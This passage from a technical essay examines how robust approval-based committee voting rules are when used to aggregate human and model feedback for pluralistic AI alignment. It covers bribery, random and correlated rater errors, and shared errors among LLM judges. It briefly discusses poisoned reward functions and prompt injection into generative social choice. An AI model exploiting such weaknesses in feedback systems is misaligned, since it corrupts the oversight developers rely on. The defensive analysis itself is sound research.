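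Limiting the number of approvals per ballot also reduces how much influence one account has. If each ballot allows only two approvals, one rater can shift a PAV difference by at most three points. But raters who find many answers acceptable can no longer approve them all.

The rater radius is the committee version of the margin of victory, which also counts whole ballots. Flips are the natural unit for stray clicks and recording errors, but a developer should count raters when the concern is bought or hijacked accounts.

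### Changing the result and choosing the result

Most attackers want a particular outcome, such as removing a candidate or installing a chosen one. Researchers call the second kind of attack constructive bribery. In *Bribery as a Measure of Candidate Success*, Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon (2017) measure how close a losing candidate came to winning by how much bribery it would take to elect them. In their example, nine voters elect two candidates under AV. Candidate *a* has seven approvals, *b* has five, *c* has four and *p* has one, so *a* and *b* win.

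| Goal | Additions | Removals | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the set of winning committees | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove *b* from every winning committee | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Put *p* on at least one winning committee | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Remove *a* from every winning committee | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The paper gives the figures for *p*, and the others follow from the approval totals. The radius is 1 because *c* is only one approval behind *b*. Installing *p* takes four additions, or enough removals to bring both *b* and *c* down to *p*'s single approval. Getting *a* off the committee takes fewer flips with removals than with additions, because additions would have to lift both *b* and *c* above seven. A developer worried about one harmful answer would learn little from this profile's radius.

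Under AV, the smallest set of changes that elects a candidate is easy to calculate for all three operations. For swaps, the problem becomes NP-hard if each swap has its own weight, which might reflect how willing a voter is to change their mind, and the goal is the lowest total weight. A low-weight swap can then move an approval that a more useful swap would have moved.

Removing named candidates under AV is also easy if the attack is measured by the number of approvals added or removed. Yang shows that it becomes hard if the attack is measured by the number of ballots changed, even with only one candidate to remove. In the proof, most ballots omit just two of that candidate's rivals, and rewriting such a ballot helps only those two. The attacker has to raise the scores of *k* rivals with a limited number of ballots, which is possible only if there is a set of *k* rivals in which every pair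 is omitted from some ballot. Finding such a set is the clique problem, which is known to be hard. The untargeted rater radius under AV avoids this difficulty because it depends only on one weak committee member and one strong outsider.

Ballots with a simple pattern do not always make the attacker's calculation easier. *Bribery Can Get Harder in Structured Multiwinner Approval Election* (2022) studies cases such as candidates arranged along a line, with each voter approving one unbroken stretch of it. Many of these problems are intractable even under AV.

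Under CC and PAV, an attacker may not know whether they need to act at all. Yang proves that it is hard to decide whether a given candidate is already absent from every winning committee, even when no voter approves more than two candidates.

### Why hardness is a poor defence

An attacker can manipulate a feedback system without solving the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest set of flips that works. Any working set they can carry out is enough, and under the greedy rules they can test a guess by running the rule. The defender has the harder task, because stating the radius requires showing that no smaller set of flips works anywhere in the profile.

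Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) give a fast method for GreedyCC when the attacker only adds approvals for a favourite candidate *p*. For each round, the attacker works out how many more approvals *p* would need to win that seat, and adds them to the ballots of raters who approve no one elected so far, because only their approvals still count. The smallest number needed in any round is the answer. A similar method works for GreedyPAV.

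Ticks for other candidates could sometimes achieve the same result with fewer changes, for example by disrupting *p*'s main rival. Finding the best such plan is NP-hard, and unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a plan within any fixed multiple of the minimum. An attacker can use the easy method instead.

City budget votes show the same contrast. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, ask how many more approvals a losing project needed to be funded. Under Phragmén's rule, the smallest number of approvals that could be enough is quick to compute if they come from the voters who would help the project most. Finding the number that would be enough whichever voters added them is coNP-complete, which is about as hard as NP-complete. The team still calculated both numbers for 551 real elections, using a proportional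 rule that finishes with Phragmén's method, and each calculation took less than 20 seconds in 95% of them.

For about one project in ten, the number of added approvals that was enough for any choice of voters was almost twice the number needed with the best choice. Only an attacker who can see the ballots gains the advantage of choosing the best voters.

Boehmer and colleagues also consider adding new voters who approve only the losing project. Under Phragmén's rule, the project never needs more new voters to win than it needs approvals from well-chosen existing voters, because new voters have spent no money on other projects. An attacker who can register accounts therefore doesn't need to work out which existing ballots to change.

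NP-hardness also concerns the worst profiles of a given size, and real ballots seldom resemble an exact-cover puzzle. Yang notes that, according to several studies, many hard voting problems may be efficiently solvable for practical elections, which would help the defender as well as the attacker. If an exact calculation takes too long, a developer can publish the winner's lead as a lower limit on the radius and the smallest successful attack found so far as an upper limit. Only the lower limit is a guarantee, because a longer search may find an attack that needs fewer flips.

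## Random and correlated errors in simulations and city budget votes

The robustness radius applies to someone who finds the most damaging flips. Stray clicks and careless reading can cause flips anywhere in a profile, so a developer who worries about honest mistakes also needs to know how likely a given number of random flips is to change the committee.

With *n* raters and *m* candidates, a profile has *nm* entries, each either a tick or a blank. There are (*nm* choose *B*) ways to pick *B* of them to flip. If *x* of these leave the set of winning committees unchanged, the chance that the result survives *B* random flips is

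*x* / (*nm* choose *B*).

The radius is the smallest *B* that brings this figure below 1.

The earlier profile has 12 raters and three answers, which gives 36 entries, and there are two seats to fill. Seven raters approve *a* and *b*, one approves only *a*, and four approve only *c*.

| Rule | Radius | Single flips that leave the result unchanged | Chance of surviving one random flip |
|---|---|---|---|
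| AV | 3 | 36 of 36 | 100% |
| CC | 1 | 26 of 36 | 72% |
| PAV | 1 | 15 of 36 | 42% |

CC and PAV have the same radius, but a random flip is about twice as likely to change the result under PAV. All ten damaging flips under CC make *a* and *b* tie for the seat beside *c*, but eight of the 21 damaging flips under PAV give *a* and *b* both seats outright.

In larger profiles, random flips can be far less likely to change the result than chosen ones. In the opening example with 100 raters and five answers, 33 well-chosen flips change AV's result. The chance that 33 random flips do so is about one in 100 billion billion, because every flip has to either add an approval for *d* or remove one from the same committee member.

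Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, study a version of this problem that counts the sets of flips that get a particular project funded. They prove that exact counting is intractable for every rule they consider, even with a single voter. If the rule is quick to run, however, repeatedly making *B* random flips to the original votes and rerunning the rule gives a good estimate. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is usually within one percentage point of the true figure.

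### Simulated elections

Faliszewski and colleagues used this kind of sampling in their 2022 paper. They generated each election with a resampling model:

1. Choose a central ballot at random that approves a share *p* of the candidates, either 10% or 30%.
2. Give every voter a copy of it.
3. Go through each voter's entries, and with probability φ replace an entry with a fresh one, which is a tick with probability *p*.

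At φ = 0 all ballots are identical, and at φ = 1 they share only their average length. The researchers ran 200 elections for each setting, each with 100 candidates, 100 voters and ten seats. They added a random share of the missing approvals, or removed a random share of the existing ones, and compared the committees before and after. They tested the greedy versions of CC and PAV.

Under AV, GreedyPAV and Phragmén's rule, the committee changed nearly equally often and lost nearly the same number of members. AV has a robustness level of 1 and the other two have level *k*, so the level did not predict how these rules respond to random noise.

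GreedyCC behaved differently from the other rules, probably because it ignores voters once they have an approved member. At φ = 0.25, three members of the central ballot already cover about 99 of the 100 voters, so one or two voters and the tie-breaker decide the other seven seats.

Elections with similar ballots were more robust to random flips. At φ = 0.25 and *p* = 10%, each candidate on the central ballot gets about 78 approvals and every other candidate gets two or three, so random flips have to close a gap of about 75 approvals to change the committee under AV. At φ = 1 there is no such gap, so chance decides who wins.

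Elections in which voters approved 30% of the candidates were easier to change than those in which they approved 10%, which Faliszewski and colleagues found somewhat counterintuitive. The experiment's design probably explains much of this. With 100 candidates, a 10% central ballot contains exactly enough candidates to fill the ten-seat committee, while a 30% ballot contains thirty with about equal support, so a few approvals separate winners from losers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the central ballot has no influence at φ = 1.

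*Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* reports a similar experiment on ranked ballots, using random swaps of neighbouring candidates. Changing the committee took the most swaps on average under *k*-Borda, which has level 1.

### City budget votes

Simulated voters differ only by chance. Boehmer and colleagues instead took 460 real participatory budgeting votes from Pabulib, a public collection of such data, and added noise to the ballots. At noise level φ, they redrew each entry with probability φ, keeping the expected number of approvals on each ballot unchanged. They avoided flipping every entry with equal probability because most voters approve only a few projects, so uniform flips would mostly add approvals, making ballots unrealistically long.

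Many redrawn entries keep their original value, so a noise level of 25% flips only about 8% of the entries for a voter who approves a fifth of the projects.

The main measure is the 50%-winner threshold, the lowest noise level at which the outcome changes in more than half of the samples. The researchers tested levels up to 25% and drew 100 samples at each. They compared four rules:

- GreedyAV considers projects in order of approvals and funds each one that still fits the budget.
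- GreedyCost does the same in order of approvals per unit of cost.
- Phragmén's rule works as before, except that supporters must save up a project's actual cost.
- MES-Cost is a version of the Method of Equal Shares, a proportional rule that divides the budget equally among the voters at the start and lets supporters of a project pool their shares to buy it.

| Rule | Votes with a threshold of 25% or less | 10% or less | 5% or less | Median threshold among those at 25% or less |
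|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyAV | 77 | 34 | 17 | 12% |
| GreedyCost | 128 | 67 | 41 | 10% |
| Phragmén | 151 | 86 | 47 | 9% |
| MES-Cost | 187 | 121 | 75 | 7% |

At 25% noise, most outcomes held under every rule, from 83% of the budget votes under GreedyAV to 59% under MES-Cost. The two greedy rules were more robust than the two proportional ones. Boehmer and colleagues explain that a greedy outcome changes only if projects change places in the order. Under the proportional rules, an extra approval can also change who pays for a project, and therefore how much money those voters have left for the next one.

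This differs from the simulations, where AV and Phragmén's rule behaved alike. City projects have different costs, so one expensive project can displace several cheap ones. That source of instability is absent in a committee of model outputs, where every answer takes up one seat. But the real ballots contain blocs of voters and uneven support that the resampling model lacks. Neither experiment shows how large the gap between AV and the proportional rules would be for feedback on model outputs.

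The threshold counts any change to the outcome, however small. On average, more than 95% of the projects that originally won funding kept it, at every noise level and under every rule. Even among the 257 votes that were fragile under at least one rule, the average stayed above 90%. The instability usually comes from one or two close decisions.

In a 2019 vote in the Wrzeciono and Młociny area of Warsaw, such a decision affected several projects. GreedyAV considered an expensive project with 268 approvals just after four cheaper ones with 269 to 274. By then the expensive project no longer fitted the budget, so the money went to three others with 193 to 230 approvals. Two well-chosen flips would have moved the expensive project up one place and got it funded. It took about 102 random flips, or 0.24% of the total, to change the outcome more often than not. At that point, a funded project with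 209 approvals lost its money in more than half of the samples, mainly because other projects' approvals changed.

The funding probabilities also help to interpret close results. For some projects, the probability falls to about 50% and stays there as the noise increases, which suggests that they are effectively tied with a rival. For others, it keeps falling. In one vote under GreedyCost, an expensive project had about an even chance of being funded at 0.5% noise and no chance at 2.8%, so it had won largely by luck. A developer could run the same test on a committee of outputs and collect more ratings only for the doubtful seats.

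Neither the number of voters nor the number of projects predicted how robust an outcome was. An outcome that was fragile under one rule was often robust under another.

### Recovering a true committee

These experiments test whether noise changes the result, while *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the result is correct. The paper assumes that one committee is truly the best and that each ballot is a noisy estimate of it. In its simplest model, a voter approves each member of that committee with probability *p* above one half, and each other candidate with probability 1 − *p*. A rule passes if it almost surely returns the best committee once there are enough voters.

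Within a large family of rules, only the modal committee rule passes for every noise model in which ballots closer to the truth are more likely, however one measures closeness. This rule selects the set of *k* candidates that the most voters submitted as their exact ballot. AV is the next most robust, and CC is the least. Under milder noise, where a ballot is more likely the more it overlaps with the truth, every non-trivial rule in the family passes, including CC and PAV.

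CC fails in a model where the true committee is the most common ballot and all other ballots are equally common. Under CC, a ballot for exactly the true committee gives one point to that committee and one point to every other committee that shares at least one member with it, so even the most informative ballots don't separate the true committee from those that overlap with it.

These guarantees hold in the limit of infinitely many voters, but panels of raters are finite. Suppose there are 100 candidates and ten seats, and voters judge each candidate correctly 90% of the time. Only about one voter in 38,000 would approve exactly the ten correct candidates, so the modal rule is useless for a panel of 100. CC does no better, because almost any committee with a few correct members includes at least one candidate that each rater approves. AV does well, since the correct candidates average 90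 approvals and the rest average ten.

Assuming a single true committee also conflicts with pluralistic alignment, because it treats a minority's preferences as noise. The model suits narrower questions, such as which answers contain a factual error. Even there, its guarantee depends on voters making mistakes independently.

### When errors share a cause

Suppose each of *n* raters makes a certain error with probability *q*. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if rater *i* makes the error and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). If the errors of any two raters have correlation *r*, their covariance is *rq*(1 − *q*). The variance of the total number of errors is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

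Var(*X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ) = *nq*(1 − *q*) + *n*(*n* − 1)*rq*(1 − *q*) = *nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Correlation leaves the average number of errors at *nq* but multiplies the variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, a factor statisticians call the design effect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies it to panels of language models that judge other models' responses. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives an effective panel size, the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much. As *n* grows, the effective size approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

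Suppose 100 raters approve an answer that leads its nearest rival by 12 approvals under AV, and each rater wrongly withdraws that approval with probability 5%. Twelve errors would produce a tie, and the average is five. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √4.75, or about 2.2, so twelve errors is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation *r* between raters' errors is 0.2, the variance is 20.8 times as large and the standard deviation is about 9.9, so twelve errors is only 0.7 standard deviations above the mean.

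The chance of a tie or worse depends on both *r* and how the errors cluster. In the table, both kinds of shared error have a correlation of exactly 0.2.

| How the errors arise | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of at least 12 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater errs independently with probability 5% | 5 | 2.2 | 0.4% |
| In 5 tasks out of 24, each rater errs with probability 24%; in the rest, nobody errs | 5 | 9.9 | 21% |
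| In 1 task out of 96, everyone errs; in the rest, each rater errs with probability 4% | 5 | 9.9 | 1.1% |

An instruction that confuses a quarter of raters on some tasks therefore overturns this margin far more often than a rare fault that misleads every rater, even though the average correlation is the same in both cases. The rare fault does more damage when it happens because it would overturn any margin.

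Hiring more raters helps only against independent errors. With 10,000 raters, a margin of 1,200 approvals is 32 standard deviations above the mean number of errors if errors are independent, but only 0.7 if the correlation between errors is *r* = 0.2.

The flips in the noise experiments were independent (*r* = 0), so the results are little guide to how well a committee would withstand shared mistakes. A developer can adapt the method by first drawing a shared cause, such as a misread guideline that affects one answer, and then flipping the affected approvals on the ballots of the raters it reaches. An attacker who coordinates raters could produce the same pattern.

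### Similar preferences and similar mistakes

Ballots may be correlated because raters want the same things. In the simulations, similar ballots made the committee harder to change because popular candidates led by wide margins. But ballots may also be correlated because the same mistake moved them in the same direction, and then a wide margin offers little protection.

Ballots alone don't show whether raters made correlated errors. If 90 of 100 raters approve an answer, they may all have checked it or all trusted the same false citation. An agreement score would be equally high in both cases. To measure error correlation, a researcher needs an independent way to tell which judgments are wrong.

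Low correlation between judges' votes can mislead too. Hossain and colleagues tested ten language-model judges, several of which tended to favour a response because of its position on the page. The researchers reversed the reference labels on up to a fifth of the response pairs, choosing pairs where the biased judges already supported the answer that the reversal made wrong. This created wrong majorities concentrated in one group of judges. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent as its majority decisions became less reliable.

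### Shared errors among language-model judges

Many feedback systems use models as raters, and researchers can measure their shared errors on questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Majority voting was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single judge, whereas it would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

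Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made by giving each of five small open-weight models two styles of prompt. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on more than 90% of pairs but had an error correlation of 0.56. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models.

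Kohli estimates an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of ten human annotators, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. This probably understates how much people err together, because these data treat the human majority's answer as correct, even when most annotators make the same mistake.

The last column applies each correlation to the example with 100 raters, a 5% error rate and a margin of 12. Correlations vary with the task, so the column indicates only the rough size of the effect.

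| Panel | Error correlation | Effective size | Margin above the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters | 0 | All of them | 3.2 |
| Ten human annotators (Kohli) | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 | 0.8–1.1 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
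| Three frontier models from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Using models from different vendors did little to reduce correlated errors in these experiments. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a way to check labels when judges share a bias, lists shared model families, training data, prompts and evaluation criteria as factors that lead judges to similar errors. But Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference in that panel, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

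Mixing strong and weak models worked better. The correlation between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective size. However, the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs in one dataset, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to explain why lower correlation may not help much. If two judges have error rates *q*₁ and *q*₂ and correlation *r*, both are wrong together with probability

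*q*₁*q*₂ + *r*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)).

Two raters with 5% error rates will both be wrong 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, and 1.2% of the time if the correlation *r* is 0.2. A less correlated partner can still lead to more shared errors if it makes more errors of its own. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

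Voting does not remove correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but counting votes could not identify which one.

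### Shared causes among human raters

Human raters in one project usually read the same guidelines. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) argues that annotators' errors are independent only if they come from mistakes or inattention rather than a bias related to the content. Clear guidelines make independence more likely, because most remaining errors are then slips. But if a clear guideline is wrong, careful raters will all make the same error by following it.

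Raters' choices also become correlated when a model suggests labels to them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. People adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. Those who saw suggestions did not work faster, but they felt more confident.

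Each annotator in that experiment made a separate decision, and a majority of five would normally filter out one person's mistake. When all five had seen the same suggestion, a mistake in it could affect all five votes. The models also scored better when these assisted labels were treated as the correct answers, so a developer could mistake the models' influence for accuracy. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) avoids this by showing people the model's output only after they have made their own judgment.

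Raters may also consult a language model without telling anyone. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by language models, and about a third of the 44 had noticed suspicious similarity between different workers' answers. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants recruited through the platform Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions.

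Those figures concern written answers, and nobody knows whether they carry over to approval ballots. Detection would be harder with ballots, because the survey's respondents relied mainly on writing style and unusually fast completion, and ballots contain no writing. If many raters ask the same popular model which answers to approve, their errors will be about as correlated as if the developer had asked that model repeatedly.

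None of these studies measures whether human raters from the same data vendor share more errors than raters from different vendors. A developer could test this with questions whose answers are known. Kohli's estimates of effective panel size settled after about 200 items, so the test need not be large. But raters may not make the same errors on these questions as on the contested judgments for which a developer wants a representative committee.

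Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Each judge assesses two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A judge that accepts both has made an error, and two judges that each accept both share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It missed every case in which both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, because neither model contradicted itself.

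## How systems that select outputs or reward models differ from an election

Calculating the robustness radius requires a complete table of which candidates each voter approves. Systems that choose representative outputs or build sets of reward models rarely have one. Some collect only a few judgments from each person, and others use a language model to predict what people would approve.

### Votes on comments

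Polis, an online platform that governments have used for public consultations, comes closest to an approval election. Participants write short comments and mark whether they agree with other people's comments. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) treats the participants as voters, the comments as candidates and agreement as approval. The committee is the short list of comments that summarises the discussion.

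Polis's main list contains the comments with the most support among the people who saw them. This amounts to AV, so a narrow majority can fill the whole list. Polis also groups participants with similar opinions and shows comments that distinguish each group, but this method does not formally guarantee representation.

Most of each ballot is blank. In a Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average person voted on about 10.6 of them. Halpern and colleagues designed a version of PAV for such ballots that chooses which comments each new participant sees. It starts with an arbitrary committee, shows it to participants alongside other comments, and uses their votes to estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the PAV score. It then makes the most promising replacement and repeats the process until no replacement would raise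 the score enough. With enough participants, the final committee very probably satisfies extended justified representation.

The researchers simulated this on 13 past Polis discussions, with 20 votes per person. A more data-efficient version of the algorithm passed a strict test of representation in 83% of runs, compared with 62% for AV, even though AV had access to every vote. The researchers filled in missing votes with a statistical model, but a live system would ask participants instead.

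### Statements written by a language model

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, do without a fixed list of candidates. In their trial, 100 US residents answered open questions about abortion policy. They also rated five example statements from 0 to 6 according to how well each captured their view. The system then built a slate of five new statements:

1. GPT-4o wrote candidate statements for groups of participants with similar opinions.
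2. GPT-4o predicted how each participant would rate each candidate, using that person's survey answers.
3. The system chose the statement with the best 20th-highest predicted rating, then set aside the 20 participants with the highest predicted ratings for it.
4. It repeated these steps with the remaining participants until it had five statements.

The participants are the voters and the slate is the committee, but the ballots are predictions, because these 100 people never saw the final statements. To check the predictions, the team hid one of each person's five ratings and had GPT-4o predict it. The average error was 0.93 points. When two true ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time.

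If the model wrote statements and predicted ratings perfectly, the slate would satisfy balanced justified representation. Under this condition, each statement is matched to an equal share of the participants, and no group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating the statements matched to them below it.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel to *Generative Social Choice* with the same main title, count each statement's length in words toward a total limit. With 80 people and a limit of 160 words, a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. Their system, PROSE, needs only free text about each person, such as a drug review, which GPT-4o uses to predict how strongly that person would approve a statement. PROSE first counts only the strongest approvals, then includes weaker ones when no statement has enough support.

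The team evaluated PROSE's slates with a different GPT-4o prompt rather than asking the people whose text went into PROSE to rate them. The two prompts' predictions had a fairly low correlation, so the choice of prompt can change many ballots even without an attack.

### Simulated people

In simulation-augmented generation, a language model consults simulated individuals before answering a contentious question. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study which individuals the model should consult. Each simulated individual is a voter, and the response that individual would give is one of the candidates.

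Every voter starts with a budget of 1 and approves any response they value above a steadily falling threshold. As soon as a response's supporters together hold *n*/*k*, the process deducts that amount from their budgets and adds the response to the slate. It stops at *k* responses. The language model would then combine them into one answer, a step that Kraiczy and colleagues leave for future work.

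Generating a response from every simulated person would be slow, so the practical version uses a smaller model to predict where each response would lie in a numerical space. People tend to agree with responses close to their own in this space. The system runs the election on the predicted positions and generates only the *k* winning responses. The researchers tested it on simulations of 310 users of Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Polis, and of Reddit users. They measured how well the winning responses represented the simulated people, but not the real users.

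### Reward models without an election

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of weighted reward functions. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, functions with about 70% of the total weight should score it higher. Training adds one function at a time to correct the remaining mismatch between the weights and the annotators' preferences. A developer can then train a separate language model on each function and either show users several answers or choose one model at random according to the weights.

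This method has no ballots, because it uses only the share of annotators who prefer each response and discards their identities. It also has no list of candidate reward functions to vote on. Changing one comparison will usually alter the fitted functions or weights slightly, so a radius that counted any change would nearly always be 1. A useful measure would have to specify how large a change must be to count.

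The method can discard functions that disagree with annotators unusually often. Suppose the typical gap between the functions' weighted shares and the annotators' shares is one percentage point, and the best single function would disagree with a random annotator on 10% of comparisons. Under one version of the paper's theorem, a developer can then remove every function that disagrees on more than 56%. These functions carry at most a quarter of the weight, but removing them could widen the typical gap to 26 points. The rule would remove a small set of poisoned functions with extreme preferences, along with functions that represent a genuine minority with equally unusual views.

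Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses personal reward models as a jury. Every juror's model combines the same *K* basic scoring functions *v*₁ to *v*_K, with personal weights *w*. Juror *i* scores a response *y* as

Rᵢ(*y*) = *w*ᵢ₁*v*₁(*y*) + … + *w*ᵢ_K *v*_K(*y*).

A new juror therefore needs only *K* weights, which Freedman fitted from 20 comparisons per person in one example. For each prompt, a language model writes several responses and every juror ranks all of them. Instant runoff voting then picks one winner by repeatedly eliminating the response that the fewest jurors rank first. The jurors are the voters, and the system draws them at random, with equal numbers from each period in which it collected preferences.

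Freedman tested juries of 30 simulated annotators with values meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. On a question about marriage, the output that won most often under instant runoff was the winner in only 41% of 200 randomly drawn mixed juries, so the choice of jurors can change the output even if nobody alters a ballot.

### Leaderboards that protect groups of users

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) treats language models as the candidates and the top *k* places on a leaderboard as the committee. Users compare two models' outputs at a time. The aim is local stability, meaning that no more than 1/*k* of users prefer any one outside model to every model in the top *k*.

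The researchers show why it is not enough to know what share of users prefers each model in a pair. In one population, 60% of users rank six models from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in reverse. Another population has ten equally common rankings, but the shares for every pair are the same as in the first. A leaderboard based on these shares therefore puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top in both cases. These three include each user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

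To tell such populations apart, the algorithm needs several comparisons from each user. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the algorithm can select a committee of *k* models for which at most about a fraction 16/*k* of users prefer any one outside model to every member. For a committee of ten, this bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. In experiments based on data from the LMArena leaderboard, the algorithm did much better than the bound.

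### Comparing the systems with an approval election

| System | Judgments | Does every rater judge every candidate? | Are the raters fixed? | Are the candidates fixed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive PAV for Polis | Observed approvals | No | No, people join over time | Only after a submission deadline | Set of comments |
| Generative social choice | Predicted ratings | Only through predictions | Yes | No, a model writes them | Set of five statements |
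| PROSE | Predicted approval levels | Only through predictions | Yes | No, a model writes them | Set of statements within a word limit |
| Simulation-augmented generation | Predicted approvals | Only through predictions | A fixed pool of simulated people | No, they depend on the prompt | Set of *k* responses |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Observed comparisons, pooled | No | No, the system samples annotators | No list, since training creates the functions | Weighted set of reward functions |
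| Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment | Predicted rankings | Only through reward models | No, the system draws a jury | No, a model writes them for each prompt | One response |
| Pluralistic leaderboards | Observed comparisons | No | No, the system samples users | Yes, at any one time | Ranking whose top *k* form a set |

Of these systems, only the Polis method uses approval ballots that people filled in themselves. Generative social choice, PROSE and simulation-augmented generation apply ideas from approval voting to predictions. None of the seven elects reward models by approval vote. Freedman suggests justified representation as a possible standard for choosing a jury, but leaves this to future work.

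### When a model predicts the ballots

In an ordinary election, one corrupted entry affects one candidate on one ballot. In generative social choice, a participant's survey answers determine every rating GPT-4o predicts for them. One false answer can therefore change their whole ballot, a possibility the rater radius already accounts for.

A participant's answers also go into the prompts that GPT-4o uses to write statements. Fish and colleagues say the system is not ready for high-stakes use until developers harden it against malicious input, such as prompt injection, in which input text acts as an instruction to the model. A successful injection could change the statements available to everyone, and neither radius measures this effect.

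Errors in a shared predictor can affect every ballot. If GPT-4o misreads one phrase in a statement, it may predict the wrong rating for all 100 participants. In Freedman's system, an error *d* in *v*₁(*y*) changes juror *i*'s score for the response by *w*ᵢ₁*d*, so one corrupted function can reorder many jurors' rankings at once. Suppose *v*₁ measures respect for authority, and poisoned training data raise one response's score on it by 1. A juror with a weight of 1.2 then rates the response 1.2 points higher, while one with a weight of −0.4 rates it 0.4 points lower.

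Freedman argues that a diverse jury makes it harder for a language model to exploit flaws in a reward model, because the other jurors dilute any one juror's flaws. This holds for errors in a juror's personal weights, but a diverse jury gives less protection against errors in the functions that all jurors share.

For predicted ballots, a limit on the size of each error can be more useful than a count of flips. Boehmer and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a slower version of their algorithm, assuming that every predicted rating is within β levels of the truth and that the statement generator works perfectly. The algorithm may overestimate a person's rating of their assigned statement by β and underestimate their rating of a better one by β. A large enough group may therefore end up below the level it could have claimed, but at least one member will be no more than 2β levels below it. The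 guarantee holds even if all the predictions are wrong in the same direction, so it covers the correlated errors that a flip count handles badly.

Kraiczy and colleagues give a similar bound in terms of angles in their numerical space. Let α be the largest angle between a real person's preferences and their simulation's response, and let η be the largest error in predicting where that response lies. If every member of a large enough group lies within an angle β of some response, the slate includes a response within β + 2α + 4η of at least one of them. With β = 10° and α = η = 5°, the bound is 40°. A response's value to a person is the cosine of the angle between them, so these errors lower the guaranteed value from 0.98 to 0.77. Because α and η are the largest errors for anyone in the pool, one badly corrupted profile can make the guarantee useless, even if it hardly changes the slate.

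A radius calculated from predicted ballots is also not very informative if the predictions are unreliable. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 raters approves each of ten statements, and 10% of the predictions are wrong. The profile then contains 100 wrong entries before any attack. If its radius is 20, the errors already outnumber the flips needed to change the result, although they may not be in the entries that would change it.

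### When most of the ballot is blank

Suppose one seat remains. Among 100 raters, 50 saw answer *a* and 30 of them approved it, while 10 saw answer *b* and 7 of them approved it.

| Treatment of the missing judgments | Approvals for *a* | Approvals for *b* | Winner | Flips needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
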